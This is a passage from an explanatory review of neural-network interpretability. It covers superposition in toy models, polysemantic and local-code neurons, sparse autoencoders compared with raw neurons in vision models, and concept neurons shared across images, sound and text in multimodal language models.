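No such function acts on the entries of the list that a transformer passes from block to block. This may be why random directions in BERT produced patterns about as often as single entries did. Zhou and colleagues offer a related explanation for why networks with batch normalization have few detectors. Their intuition is that rescaling the activations may make it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training.

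### How a layer can hold more features than neurons

The main reason for a neuron to respond to unrelated things is that its layer has more features to represent than neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Superposition uses these extra directions to represent more features, which causes some interference between them.

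Suppose a network has to pass on three features using only two numbers, which can be positive or negative. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). It represents several features at once by adding their directions. It reads a feature back by measuring the activity along that feature's direction and applying ReLU.

| Active features | Readouts of the three features | After ReLU |
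|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference completely. When two are active, the network outputs the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the output is the same as if none were active.

Sharing two axes among three features is worthwhile when the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. The alternative is to give two features an axis each and drop the third, always guessing its average value. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, dropping one gives an average squared error of 0.0099, while sharing gives about 0.00015, some 65 times less. When each is present in half of inputs, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.25 for dropping one.

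Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern by training small networks. Each network received a list x of made-up features, compressed it into a shorter list and tried to recover the original using

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where each column of W is one feature's direction and b is a list of constants. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Errors on some features counted more than errors on others, which is what the paper means by "importance".

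With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were zero. When they were never zero, the network gave the two most important features directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, it would have stored only the two most important features, no matter how often the features were zero.

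Opposite directions work well because an active feature gives the opposite feature a negative readout, which ReLU sets to zero. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature gives each neighbour a positive readout of about 0.31. The network's slightly negative constants in b removed some of this interference.

Importance affects which features a network stores together. Dropping a feature that hardly matters adds little error, but interference with a very important feature adds a lot. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store two features in one number. A network could ignore either feature or store both in opposite directions. The best choice changed abruptly as the features became rarer or their relative importance changed.

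Finding the right direction doesn't fully separate features in superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* relies on the final ReLU to remove interference, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that some of the overlapping directions must themselves be polysemantic. In the three-feature example, activity along the first direction changes whenever either of the other features is active.

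### From dedicated neurons to shared ones

The compression example shows how a layer can hold extra features, but not why some neurons respond to one feature and others to several. It applies no function to the two numbers in the middle, so rotating the three directions together would make no difference. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the middle layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons.

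| How often each feature was active | What the five neurons represented |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time or more | One feature each |
| 20% to 50% | Three had their own features; two shared three more |
| 15% | Two had their own features; three shared five more |
| 12% | One had its own feature; four shared six more |
| 5% to 8% | All five shared eight features |
| 4% or less | Each of the ten features used a different pair of neurons |

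For each case, the researchers trained 1,000 networks and showed the best one, so a typical network might be less tidy. The ReLU in the middle layer also did nothing useful in this task, and training led to networks that avoided its effects where possible.

The researchers then had a network compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that needs the ReLU. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. The researchers gave the network 40 neurons and 100 features. When features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron had a single feature. At 3%, a few neurons were highly mixed and represented the less important features. At 0.1%, all of them were highly mixed. The network could therefore calculate with features in superposition as well as store them.

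At intermediate levels, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, while moderate ones would come from a mixture. This could be one reason labels based on top images often fail at moderate activations.

There is some evidence that real image classifiers follow the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues report that InceptionV1 has a larger share of mixed neurons in its later layers. They suggest this is because later features are rarer. A floppy ear, for example, appears in far fewer places than an edge. The theory also predicts that adding neurons should allow more features to have a neuron of their own. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 neurons, they found detectors for many more concepts, with accuracy within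 about half a point of the standard network's. But increasing the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added few new concepts. The network may have run out of concepts useful for recognising scenes, or it may have been unable to separate any more.

Neither result is a direct test. A layer with more neurons also has more chances to match a label, and nobody knows the true list of features in InceptionV1 or how often each is active. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced some of the basic results on small networks, which makes an error in the experiments unlikely. Redwood also found that the conditions for superposition changed considerably with the activation function. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and are especially doubtful about the neat geometry.

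Results from the small networks also suggest which features are likely to share a neuron. Features that tended to occur together usually received directions at right angles, while features that never occurred together received opposite ones. Cat faces and the fronts of cars seldom occupy the same part of a photograph, so confusing them would rarely cause errors. But the analogy is loose, because opposite directions would make one feature excite a neuron and the other inhibit it, whereas InceptionV1's neuron responds to both.

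### Other explanations for mixed neurons

A layer can have mixed neurons even if it has enough neurons for every feature. This can happen when the features are rotated relative to the neuron axes, as in the test by Bau and colleagues. With two features and two neurons, for example, the features can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, so both neurons respond to both features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists this possibility alongside superposition. It also suggests that dropout may cause mixing by leading a network to spread each feature over several neurons.

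Chance is another possible cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues of networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random weights at the start of training can favour the same neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep those features on that neuron. Lecomte and colleagues showed this in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

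Penalising activity is therefore an unreliable remedy. Elhage and colleagues could easily remove superposition from their small networks by penalising the middle layer's total activity, but the networks then made larger errors. In the situation Lecomte and colleagues studied, a similar penalty could preserve the mixing.

Training the same network from many random starting points could help distinguish the two explanations. If cats and cars share a neuron by chance, different networks should pair cats with different things. Under superposition, the same pairs should recur more often, because which features occur together would influence which ones share a neuron. Researchers could run the same test on CLIP's conjoined neurons, whose origin Goh and colleagues left open.

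*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that a list of neurons that respond to unrelated things can't prove superposition. A researcher would also have to show that the features' directions are not at right angles and that a specified method can recover the features. To show that the layer holds more features than it has neurons, the researcher would have to show that the method can recover more features than there are neurons.

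It can also be unclear whether a neuron's concepts are unrelated. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that we can confidently call a neuron polysemantic if it combines features that occur independently, which researchers can guarantee in artificial data but not in photographs. A looser definition can make polysemanticity seem more common than it is. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30% for more than one class of text. In the language model GPT-2, two classes of film review shared more than 60% of their most active neurons. But a neuron that responded to any discussion of films could be highly active for both classes without having unrelated meanings.

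Mixed neurons also occur in more recent vision models, such as DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) examine how the different meanings reach a neuron. For each of the neuron's strongest activations, they multiply every input by its weight to see which earlier neurons contributed. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 from a fur neuron and 3 from a water neuron, each with an activation of 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise. An image of a dog gives contributions of (2, 0) and an image of an ocean gives (0, 3), so the two kinds of image form separate groups.

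The method gives each group its own smaller unit and divides the original weights among these units. The divided weights add up to the original ones, so the units' outputs sum to the neuron's value before ReLU and the network's answers don't change. Bağcı and colleagues report that the new units respond to more coherent sets of images. But the method assumes that different concepts reach the neuron through different inputs. If the earlier layer also stores its features in superposition, some of those inputs will carry more than one concept, and the separation may be incomplete.

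### When networks learn a neuron for one category

According to Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Bowers and colleagues showed in 2014 that networks learn local codes, in which each neuron responds to one thing, when they have to keep several items active at once. Without such codes, they risk what psychologists call the "superposition catastrophe", in which the patterns for different items blend and become ambiguous.

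Suppose four neurons represent a cat as (1, 1, 0, 0), a dog as (0, 0, 1, 1), a car as (1, 0, 1, 0) and a tree as (0, 1, 0, 1). A cat and a dog together give (1, 1, 1, 1), but so do a car and a tree. With one neuron per item, the two scenes would give different patterns. "Superposition" here means adding the patterns of things present at the same time, whereas Elhage and colleagues use it to mean storing more features than there are neurons. The two ideas are compatible because in both, sharing neurons causes problems when several things are active together. A network that often has to represent many things at once therefore benefits more from keeping them on separate neurons.

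In the 2018 study, Gale and colleagues looked for other conditions that produce local codes. They trained networks with one hidden layer to sort lists of 500 ones and zeros into ten categories. Lists in the same category shared a block of ones, and the rest of each list was random. They counted a neuron as a local code only if its activation for every member of a category was higher than for any other input, or lower than for any other input.

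All the networks classified their training patterns perfectly, and local codes usually made up between 0 and 10% of the hidden layer. Under the standard settings, local codes were most numerous with about 1,000 hidden neurons and became fewer in larger layers. Networks formed more of them when there were fewer examples per category and when the random part of each list contained fewer 1s. Randomly changing bits in the shared block made local codes rarer, and they nearly disappeared once about 40% of those bits had changed. A reliable common property therefore seems necessary for local codes to form, at least on this task.

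The output format also affected how many local codes formed. Most of the networks represented each category as an output pattern of 50 ones and zeros. When each category had its own output neuron instead, very few local codes formed in the hidden layer. Gale and colleagues conclude that such codes are unlikely in the layer just before the output of an ordinary classifier. AlexNet fits this prediction, since no neuron in its last hidden layers passed a similar test, but ImageNet photographs vary so much that the neurons might have failed it anyway.

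Dropout, which switches off some neurons during training, had little effect on the number of local codes at the usual rates. The average was 18 without dropout, 16 with 20% of neurons off and 21 with 50% off, but it rose to 74 at 90%. Gale and colleagues suggest that local codes help a network keep working when neurons are missing. If a fifth of the neurons are off, a category with its own neuron is unaffected 80% of the time, while a pattern across the whole layer always loses some of its neurons. Backup neurons for the same category would reduce the risk further.

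Dropout has been suggested both to cause mixing and to reduce it. Zhou and colleagues' results offer some support for the idea that it reduces mixing, since an AlexNet trained without dropout had fewer object detectors, though it had more texture detectors. Dropout may do both, by encouraging a network to keep several copies of a feature without determining whether each copy responds only to that feature.

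## Are directions found by sparse autoencoders clearer than neurons?

In AlexNet, random combinations of neurons matched far fewer concepts than single neurons did, but a well-chosen combination could be clearer than any one neuron. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to choose the combinations. Gorton used one to find curve features that no single InceptionV1 neuron represented, but gave examples rather than counts. Most later comparisons, made in several other vision models, favour the learned features over raw neurons, though by very different margins.

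### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a layer's activations using only a few features at a time. If x is the list of activations for one image patch, the encoder turns it into a longer list z, and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b))),

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The encoder subtracts a list of constants, b, from the activations x and measures the result along one direction per feature, given by the rows of W_enc. After ReLU, TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the loss, ‖x − x̂‖₂, the distance between the original activations x and the reconstruction x̂. The vision model's weights stay fixed.

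Earlier versions have no TopK step and instead add a penalty on activity, λ(z₁ + z₂ + …), to the loss.

The researcher chooses both K and the number of features. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) used an autoencoder with 131,072 features, at most 256 of which could be active at once.

An autoencoder can find the correct directions and still reconstruct a layer imperfectly. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) from the layer that stores three features in two numbers, and uses them in both the encoder and the decoder. If only the second feature is present, x is (−0.5, 0.87), the values after ReLU are (0, 1, 0), and the reconstruction is exact. If the first two are present, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the values are (0.5, 0.5, 0). With K = 2, the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43),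 which has the right features at half strength.

Lanza and colleagues call the autoencoder's hidden units "neurons", as many papers do. These units belong to a network that researchers train afterwards, separate from the model they are studying. A claim that a sparse autoencoder has "monosemantic neurons" is therefore about directions in the model rather than the model's neurons.

### Ratings by people and by a language model

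*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that, in a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found autoencoder features significantly more interpretable than raw neurons across all layers. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images, then drew 640 visualizations per layer at random from features and neurons. Raters gave each visualization a score of 1 if they could interpret it, 0.5 if they might be able to, and 0 if they could not. Scores were generally lower in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

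Random sampling and blind rating make it unlikely that the result comes from hand-picked examples. But the visualizations left out moderate activations, and the researchers designed them for interpreting features, which may have helped the features somewhat.

The researchers also tested how much of the network's score for an image's category depends on a small number of units. They kept the units most important to that category, replaced the others with their median activations, and measured how much of the score remained, averaging over 1,500 ImageNet photographs and selections of different sizes. In the transformer trained on labels, selected features preserved 94.1% of the score and selected neurons 61.4%. In CLIP, selected features preserved 82.3%, selected neurons 32.4%, and randomly chosen neurons 25.0%. Part of the features' advantage arises because most of them are at zero for any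 given patch, so replacing them with a median of zero changes nothing, whereas most raw neurons are active to some degree.

Zhou and colleagues, who proposed weighting images by activation instead of using a cut-off, ran a smaller test. They generated four pictures for each of 100 neurons and 100 features in a convolutional version of DINOv3, and the language model GPT-5.4 rated how clearly each set showed a common concept, from 1 to 4. The average rating was 2.90 for features and 2.24 for neurons. Ratings were above 2.5 for 74% of features and 28% of neurons.

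With 100 units of each kind, the gap of 46 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Relying on one automated rater is a greater concern. In the paper's main study, four people rated pictures made with the same method for 100 features, and their averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57. That range is about twice the difference between neurons and features. GPT-5.4's average in that study was also 2.90, and the researchers had drawn those 100 features from ones with high activations. If they reused the same features in the pilot, the features had an advantage over the randomly chosen neurons.

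### How much clearer are the features?

In *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison, covering the raw neurons of DINOv2 and 11 ways of replacing them. They did this to test DUNE, their method for dividing a mixed neuron into smaller units. Most of the methods had eight times as many units as the layer had neurons. The table shows a selection.

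| Units | Coherence | Label correlation | Comparisons won | Variance reconstructed | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 36.2 | 0.10 | 42.8% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Autoencoder with activity penalty | 19.3 | 0.11 | 35.3% | 47.8% | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 0.08 | 27.3% | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 0.27 | 47.4% | 88.6% | 82.2% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 52.1 | 0.30 | 49.2% | 88.7% | 82.1% |
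| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 0.33 | 55.8% | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 0.34 | 66.9% | 100% | 84.3% |

Coherence measures how similar DINOv2's own representations are for the 100 images that activate a unit most, on a scale from 0 to 100. It resembles a score that Pach and colleagues used in 2025 to study monosemantic features in vision-language models, but theirs covers a broader set of images and compares them with a separate image encoder. For the label correlation, the researchers chose one concept for each unit and tested how well it predicted the unit's activation on new images. For the comparisons, they showed three vision-language models the top nine images for each of two units from different methods, and the models voted on which set was more coherent.

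The TopK autoencoder beat raw neurons on all three measures, but its share of comparisons won was less than five percentage points higher. In a transformer trained on labels, the difference was larger (55.4% to 39.8%). Two of the autoencoders did worse than raw neurons on coherence and in the comparisons. Bağcı and colleagues trained the competing methods themselves, so poor settings may account for some of the low scores, but the results show that a sparse autoencoder does not always produce clearer units.

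The label correlations are low for every method. Even a correlation of 0.34 means a label accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a unit's activation. Some labels may be poor, but most units also seem to do more than any single concept can describe.

This test used the 768 outputs of a feed-forward network as its "neurons", not the 3,072 hidden units inside it. The human rating study seems to have used similar units, since its autoencoders worked on the list of numbers that passes from block to block. No function like ReLU acts on these units one at a time, so both studies compared features with weak candidates for concept neurons. Hidden units, or the convolutional channels in which Goh and colleagues found CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, would be a harder test for the autoencoders.

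### DUNE and the cost of an exact replacement

DUNE preserves accuracy because the weights of the smaller units add up to those of the original neuron. DINOv2 scored 84.29% with DUNE and 84.3% without it.

Any division of the weights would give the same total, so this exact match isn't evidence that DUNE has separated the concepts correctly. If a neuron has weights of 2 from a fur neuron and 3 from a water neuron, dividing them into (2, 0) and (0, 3) separates fur from water, while dividing them into (1, 1) and (1, 2) does not. The evidence that DUNE divides weights well comes from its scores for coherence and label correlation, and from an experiment on captions. When Bağcı and colleagues suppressed DUNE's units linked to an object, such as a cake, the model stopped mentioning it. At several rates of success in removing the object, the captions still mentioned more of the other objects than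 when they suppressed raw neurons or autoencoder features.

DUNE has other drawbacks. Its units are not sparse, so many are slightly active on any image, and some have negative values. It treats each neuron separately, so units from different neurons may represent the same concept, and removing the duplicates would make the replacement inexact. It also works only on linear layers and the simplest convolutions, not on attention heads.

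### Sorting features into visual, textual and multimodal

Lanza and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to test whether features respond to images, text or both. They studied LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that takes images as input, using questions and answers about pictures. For each feature, they collected the five images and the five texts with the highest average activation. They then used a larger model to label each set with a concept its items shared, or with no concept if it found nothing in common.

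If a feature had both descriptions, the researchers compared them using the text encoders of CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN. They called the feature multimodal if both encoders gave the descriptions a cosine similarity above 0.8. Otherwise, they classified it by whichever description better fitted the examples it described.

They examined the first 5,000 of the 131,072 features and classified 2,893 of them.

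| Type | Features | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | 2,291 | 79.2% |
| Visual | 470 | 16.2% |
| Multimodal | 132 | 4.6% |

The multimodal share depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 7.7% at a threshold of 0.7 and 0.8% at 0.9. The procedure may also make the two descriptions more alike than they should be, because the larger model saw the question and answer when it described the images, and saw the images when it described the texts.

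The descriptions are also uncertain. When CLIP compared a feature's images with all the descriptions in the study, the feature's own visual description was the best match 45% of the time. The figure for an earlier method was 15%, although that method described more than twice as many visual features.

These multimodal features differ from CLIP's multimodal neurons, and a feature could pass the test for one but not the other. Goh and colleagues tested whether a neuron in an image encoder responded to words visible in a picture, while Lanza and colleagues tested whether a feature responded to words in the text input.

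### Do different training runs find the same features?

If features are real parts of a network, retraining the autoencoder on the same data should find them again. Paulo and Belrose, whom Bağcı and colleagues cite, found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A feature that appears in only one run may reflect the autoencoder's random starting weights more than the vision model.

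Some newer designs find more consistent directions across training runs. The archetypal autoencoder builds each direction from averages of real activations, so the result depends less on chance. Bağcı and colleagues trained each method three times on the same DINOv2 data, paired the most similar directions from different runs and averaged their cosine similarity. The archetypal autoencoder scored 86.9%, the highest of the autoencoders, and DUNE scored 91.7%. DUNE has no random starting weights, so its three runs tested only whether its clustering was consistent. Stable directions are also not necessarily meaningful. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, scored 100% because it gives the same directions every time, but its coherence was only 33.0, lower than that of raw neurons.

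### What happens when broad concepts split?

A small autoencoder may learn one feature for dogs, while a larger one trained on the same layer learns separate features for terriers, spaniels and hounds. Both are valid, but whether the network appears to have a dog feature then depends on how many features the researcher allows. The larger autoencoder may also keep a general dog feature that doesn't respond to terriers because a separate feature covers them. The general feature's top images would not reveal this gap.

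Splitting could mean that the network represents dogs at several levels of detail. The Matryoshka autoencoder is designed to keep all the levels by training nested sets of features, so that the smallest set has to reconstruct the layer by itself. Its scores in the table are slightly better than those of the TopK autoencoder, which suggests that keeping broad features doesn't make the features less coherent. But the scores don't measure how well the method prevents splitting.

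### What does the reconstruction leave out?

The TopK autoencoder missed about 11% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, and using its reconstruction lowered accuracy by about two points. The missing part could be mostly noise, or it could include rare features whose loss would barely affect average accuracy.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* deals with this by keeping the missing part as an extra "error" unit when tracing how features affect one another. This shows where the features are insufficient. In one example, the error unit from an earlier layer contributed to a feature for the left side of an object. Nobody knows what that error unit represents, so the account of the feature is incomplete.

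### Does the sparsity rule create the structure it finds?

The most fundamental objection is that an autoencoder may produce neat features because its training rewards them. Suppose every image shows a single circle or square, coloured red or blue, and the layer has four directions at right angles, one for each colour and each shape. An autoencoder with four features can reconstruct the layer exactly by learning those directions, with two features active for each image. It can also do so by learning "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square", with only one active for each image.

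A sparsity rule favours combined features, such as "red circle", over separate features for colour and shape. If only one feature can be active per input (K = 1), only the combined features can reconstruct the layer. A penalty on total activity also favours them. If every direction has length 1, a red circle needs a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2 with separate features, but only √2, or about 1.41, with a combined one. A person would find "red circle" easy to interpret, although the layer represents colour and shape separately.

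Experiments that remove a feature answer only part of this objection. In one, researchers found a graffiti feature that contributed to the category "freight car", because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti. After examining one image from each of seven categories, they removed misleading features like this one. The network became better at distinguishing images of the real category from images with only the misleading clue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where guessing gives 0.5, and overall accuracy fell by just 0.1 points. The features clearly affected the network's answers, but removing a "red circle" feature would also affect how a network classified red circles.

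Better evidence comes from features that researchers had already found without a sparsity rule. Autoencoders trained on the vision transformer found curve features that together covered all orientations. One of them was built from simpler curves and lines, which were built from colour contrasts, much as in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in InceptionV1 by studying single neurons, so the sparsity rule can't be the only reason curve features appear. This evidence is strongest for simple visual features, because researchers have studied few abstract ones in comparable detail in both kinds of network.

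## Do language models that take images or sound have concept neurons?

The neurons described so far mostly belong to networks built to process images. A chatbot that accepts pictures also contains such a network, but most of its neurons are in a language model. Some of the language model's neurons respond to parts of a picture and make the model more likely to produce matching words.

In a language model that takes images, a vision encoder first cuts the picture into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. A projection, which can be as simple as a single table of weights, then converts each list to the same length as the lists that represent tokens, the words and word fragments the language model reads. The language model processes the converted patches and the user's question together as one sequence.

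The encoder is usually much smaller than the language model. Ferrando and colleagues studied a version of Google's Gemma 3 that joins a 400-million-parameter encoder to a 27-billion-parameter language model. Its encoder turns a picture 896 pixels wide into 4,096 tokens, while the one in InternVL3-14B turns a picture 448 pixels wide into 256 tokens.

### Where do pictures become words?

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a model that connects BEIT, an encoder trained only on images, to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. The only part trained on both images and text was the projection between them, which learned to make GPT-J write captions. The researchers compare this to William Molyneux's 1688 question to John Locke about whether a blind person who gained sight would immediately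 recognise objects known only by touch.

The researchers tested whether the projection translates images into words, in which case its output for a patch of horse should be close to GPT-J's vectors for words like "horse". They looked up the five tokens closest to each converted patch. For one patch of a snowboarding photograph, these were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". Over 1,000 photographs, the closest tokens fitted the picture no better than tokens chosen with random vectors. The two sets scored 19.17 and 19.22 respectively on CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a text fits an image. GPT-J's captions scored 23.62.

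The converted patches must still contain information about the picture, because GPT-J has no other source for its captions. But that information doesn't yet resemble words, so GPT-J's own layers must translate it.

Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiments also suggest that the language model does much of this work. When they increased the language model from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters and kept everything else the same, its descriptions of Gemma 3's visual features improved. But this may be because larger models write better descriptions.

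### The neurons that supply the words

To find the neurons responsible for a word in a caption, Schwettmann and colleagues gave each neuron an attribution score:

g = z × ∂y/∂z.

Here z is the neuron's activation at an image patch, and y is the score GPT-J gives the word before it converts scores into probabilities. The derivative ∂y/∂z measures how much y would change per unit of z for a small change in z. If z is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, then g is 0.6, which estimates how much y would fall if the neuron's activation were set to zero. A neuron that doesn't affect y has a g of zero, even if it is very active. The estimate assumes that y changes linearly with z, and the researchers call it a rough heuristic. It is fast to compute because one backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all of GPT-J's 458,752 neurons.

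They then used each neuron's outgoing weights to find the words it promotes. Neuron 2019 in layer 14, for example, is active on horses and promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

Many high-scoring neurons are harder to interpret. The researchers kept only neurons for which at least seven of the ten most promoted tokens were English words of three or more letters, which removed half of them. Even readable neurons do not always promote words for something in the picture. For one photograph, the top 20 results included neurons that promoted words such as "birds", "aircraft", "boats" and "virus".

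On average, though, the words fit the pictures. The best-fitting neuron for each image had an average CLIPScore of 23.43, compared with 21.74 when the researchers paired neurons with the wrong images. The first figure is nearly as high as the one for GPT-J's captions, but choosing the best of many neurons raises it. In all 12 categories tested, the neurons' active regions also matched the outlines of objects better than the active regions of random neurons in the same layers did.

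Ablation showed that GPT-J depends on these neurons as a group. Switching off up to 6,400 of the highest-scoring neurons lowered the probability of the chosen word by 80% on average, while switching off as many random neurons in the same layers had little effect. The captions also changed in meaning. But 6,400 is about 1.4% of GPT-J's neurons, far more than a local code would need. The researchers also selected the neurons by their estimated effect on the word, so the result is stronger evidence that the attribution score works than that any particular neuron's label is correct.

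These neurons formed differently from CLIP's multimodal neurons, which developed as its image encoder learned to match images to captions. GPT-J's weights didn't change after it was trained on text, so neuron 2019 already promoted "ponies" before GPT-J received any images. Training the projection only enabled pictures of horses to activate that neuron.

"Multimodal" also means something different here. CLIP's neurons respond to words visible in a picture, while GPT-J's respond to part of a picture and promote related words in the output.

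### How many neurons respond to both images and text?

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) tried to classify all 352,256 neurons in the language model of LLaVA 1.5. They ran 23,000 photographs with detailed descriptions through the model and, for each neuron, kept the 50 examples that activated it most. For each example, they checked whether the neuron was strongly active on several image tokens, several text tokens, both or neither.

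A neuron counted as clearly multimodal if it was active on both images and text in more than 80% of its examples. Of all the neurons, 5.5% were multimodal, 5.4% were visual, 14.2% were textual, and 5.7% responded weakly to both images and text. The other 69% (approximately) didn't clearly fit any category. One multimodal neuron responded to doughnuts in a photograph and to the word in the photograph's description. Another responded to pictures of zebras and to words like "walking" and "standing".

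These counts show which kinds of token activate a neuron, but not whether it represents the same concept in images and text. A neuron that responded to patches of sky and to commas would also count as multimodal. Xu and colleagues report that the concepts usually matched in the neurons they inspected. However, the model processes each picture together with its description, so a neuron that is active on the word "doughnuts" may partly be responding to information that attention has carried over from the picture.

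Labels for these neurons predicted their activity poorly. GPT-4o wrote a label from five of a neuron's top examples, then used it to predict the neuron's activation on each text token of new examples. Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines objects, made the predictions for image tokens. The average correlation was 0.235 for multimodal neurons, 0.240 for text neurons and 0.160 for visual ones. A correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variation. For visual neurons, labels written from randomly chosen examples did almost as well, at 0.140. Errors by the models that made the predictions probably lowered all these scores.

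Multimodal neurons were most common in LLaVA's later layers, whereas Schwettmann and colleagues found most of theirs fairly early in GPT-J. Besides using different models, the LLaVA study selected neurons by their activity and the GPT-J study by their estimated effect on a word. Xu and colleagues' ablation experiment doesn't show which neurons matter, because it targeted those that responded weakly to both images and text. Removing the 14.6% of neurons that best fitted this description lowered accuracy on questions about pictures from 65.6% to 58.9%, while removing the same number of neurons at random lowered it to 54.3%.

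### Neurons shared by sound and text

In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined three language models that accept sound and tested what the shared neurons do. They used 24 kinds of recordings, covering five emotions, nine animals, eight spoken languages, and male and female voices. To avoid mixing the inputs, they ran the recordings and the written descriptions, such as "The speaker feels angry", through the models separately.

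For each label, they scored every neuron by its average activation on recordings with that label minus its average on recordings with the other labels in the same task. A neuron that averages 3 for angry voices and 1 for each other emotion scores 2 for anger, while one that averages 9 for every emotion scores 0. They scored the neurons the same way on the written descriptions. A cross-modal concept neuron is one that ranks in the top k on both scores, and they measured the overlap with k set to 100 or 200.

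The lists for matching labels, such as angry voices and "angry" descriptions, shared more neurons than the lists for mismatched labels. The difference was statistically significant in all nine cases where the researchers could test it. They couldn't test the male and female labels, because a task with two labels allows too few rearrangements. The difference would have been hard to see by comparing the models' entire activations. Whether two labels matched accounted for less than 10% of the variation in cosine similarity, because neurons that are active for every label dominate that comparison.

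Lin and colleagues then tested the neurons by steering, which shows whether a neuron can influence an answer, and by ablation, which shows whether the model relies on it. For example, if a neuron is inactive on every real recording but has a strong connection to the answer "happy", forcing it on would make the model answer "happy", but removing it would change nothing.

To steer a model towards "happy" while it processed a sad voice, the researchers took the difference between each shared neuron's average activation on "happy" and "sad" descriptions, then added a multiple of that difference to the neuron's activation. They calculated the change only from text, but it affected what the model reported hearing. For 42 of the 72 combinations of model and label, steering these neurons produced the target answer significantly more often than steering random ones. In one of the strongest cases,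 Qwen2.5-Omni answered "happy" for every silent recording, up from 20% without steering. The best random set reached 45%, so some of the effect doesn't depend on choosing the right neurons.

In the ablation test, they switched off more and more of a task's shared neurons until accuracy fell by more than 10% and stayed down. They called the result selective if accuracy fell on that task before it fell on the other three. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition declined after they switched off 1,618 neurons, while the other tasks held up until they had switched off 71,812.

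| Model | Labels that steering affected more than chance | Tasks with selective damage from ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 18 of 24 | 4 of 4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17 of 24 | 4 of 4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 7 of 24 | 2 of 4 |

Nine of the ten selective results held in more than 90% of random resamplings of the test data. The tenth, Audio Flamingo 3's result for male and female voices, held in only 39%, so it is doubtful. Switching off the shared neurons also did about as much damage as switching off the neurons most specific to audio. This is good evidence that the models rely on the shared neurons, though again as groups of hundreds or thousands.

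Steering and ablation sometimes gave different results. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, steering had no significant effect on whether the model reported a male or female voice, but ablating only 317 neurons, the smallest number for any task in the study, selectively damaged performance on that task. In the same model, steering worked for two of the nine animal-sound labels, but ablation harmed the other tasks as soon as it harmed the animal-sound task.

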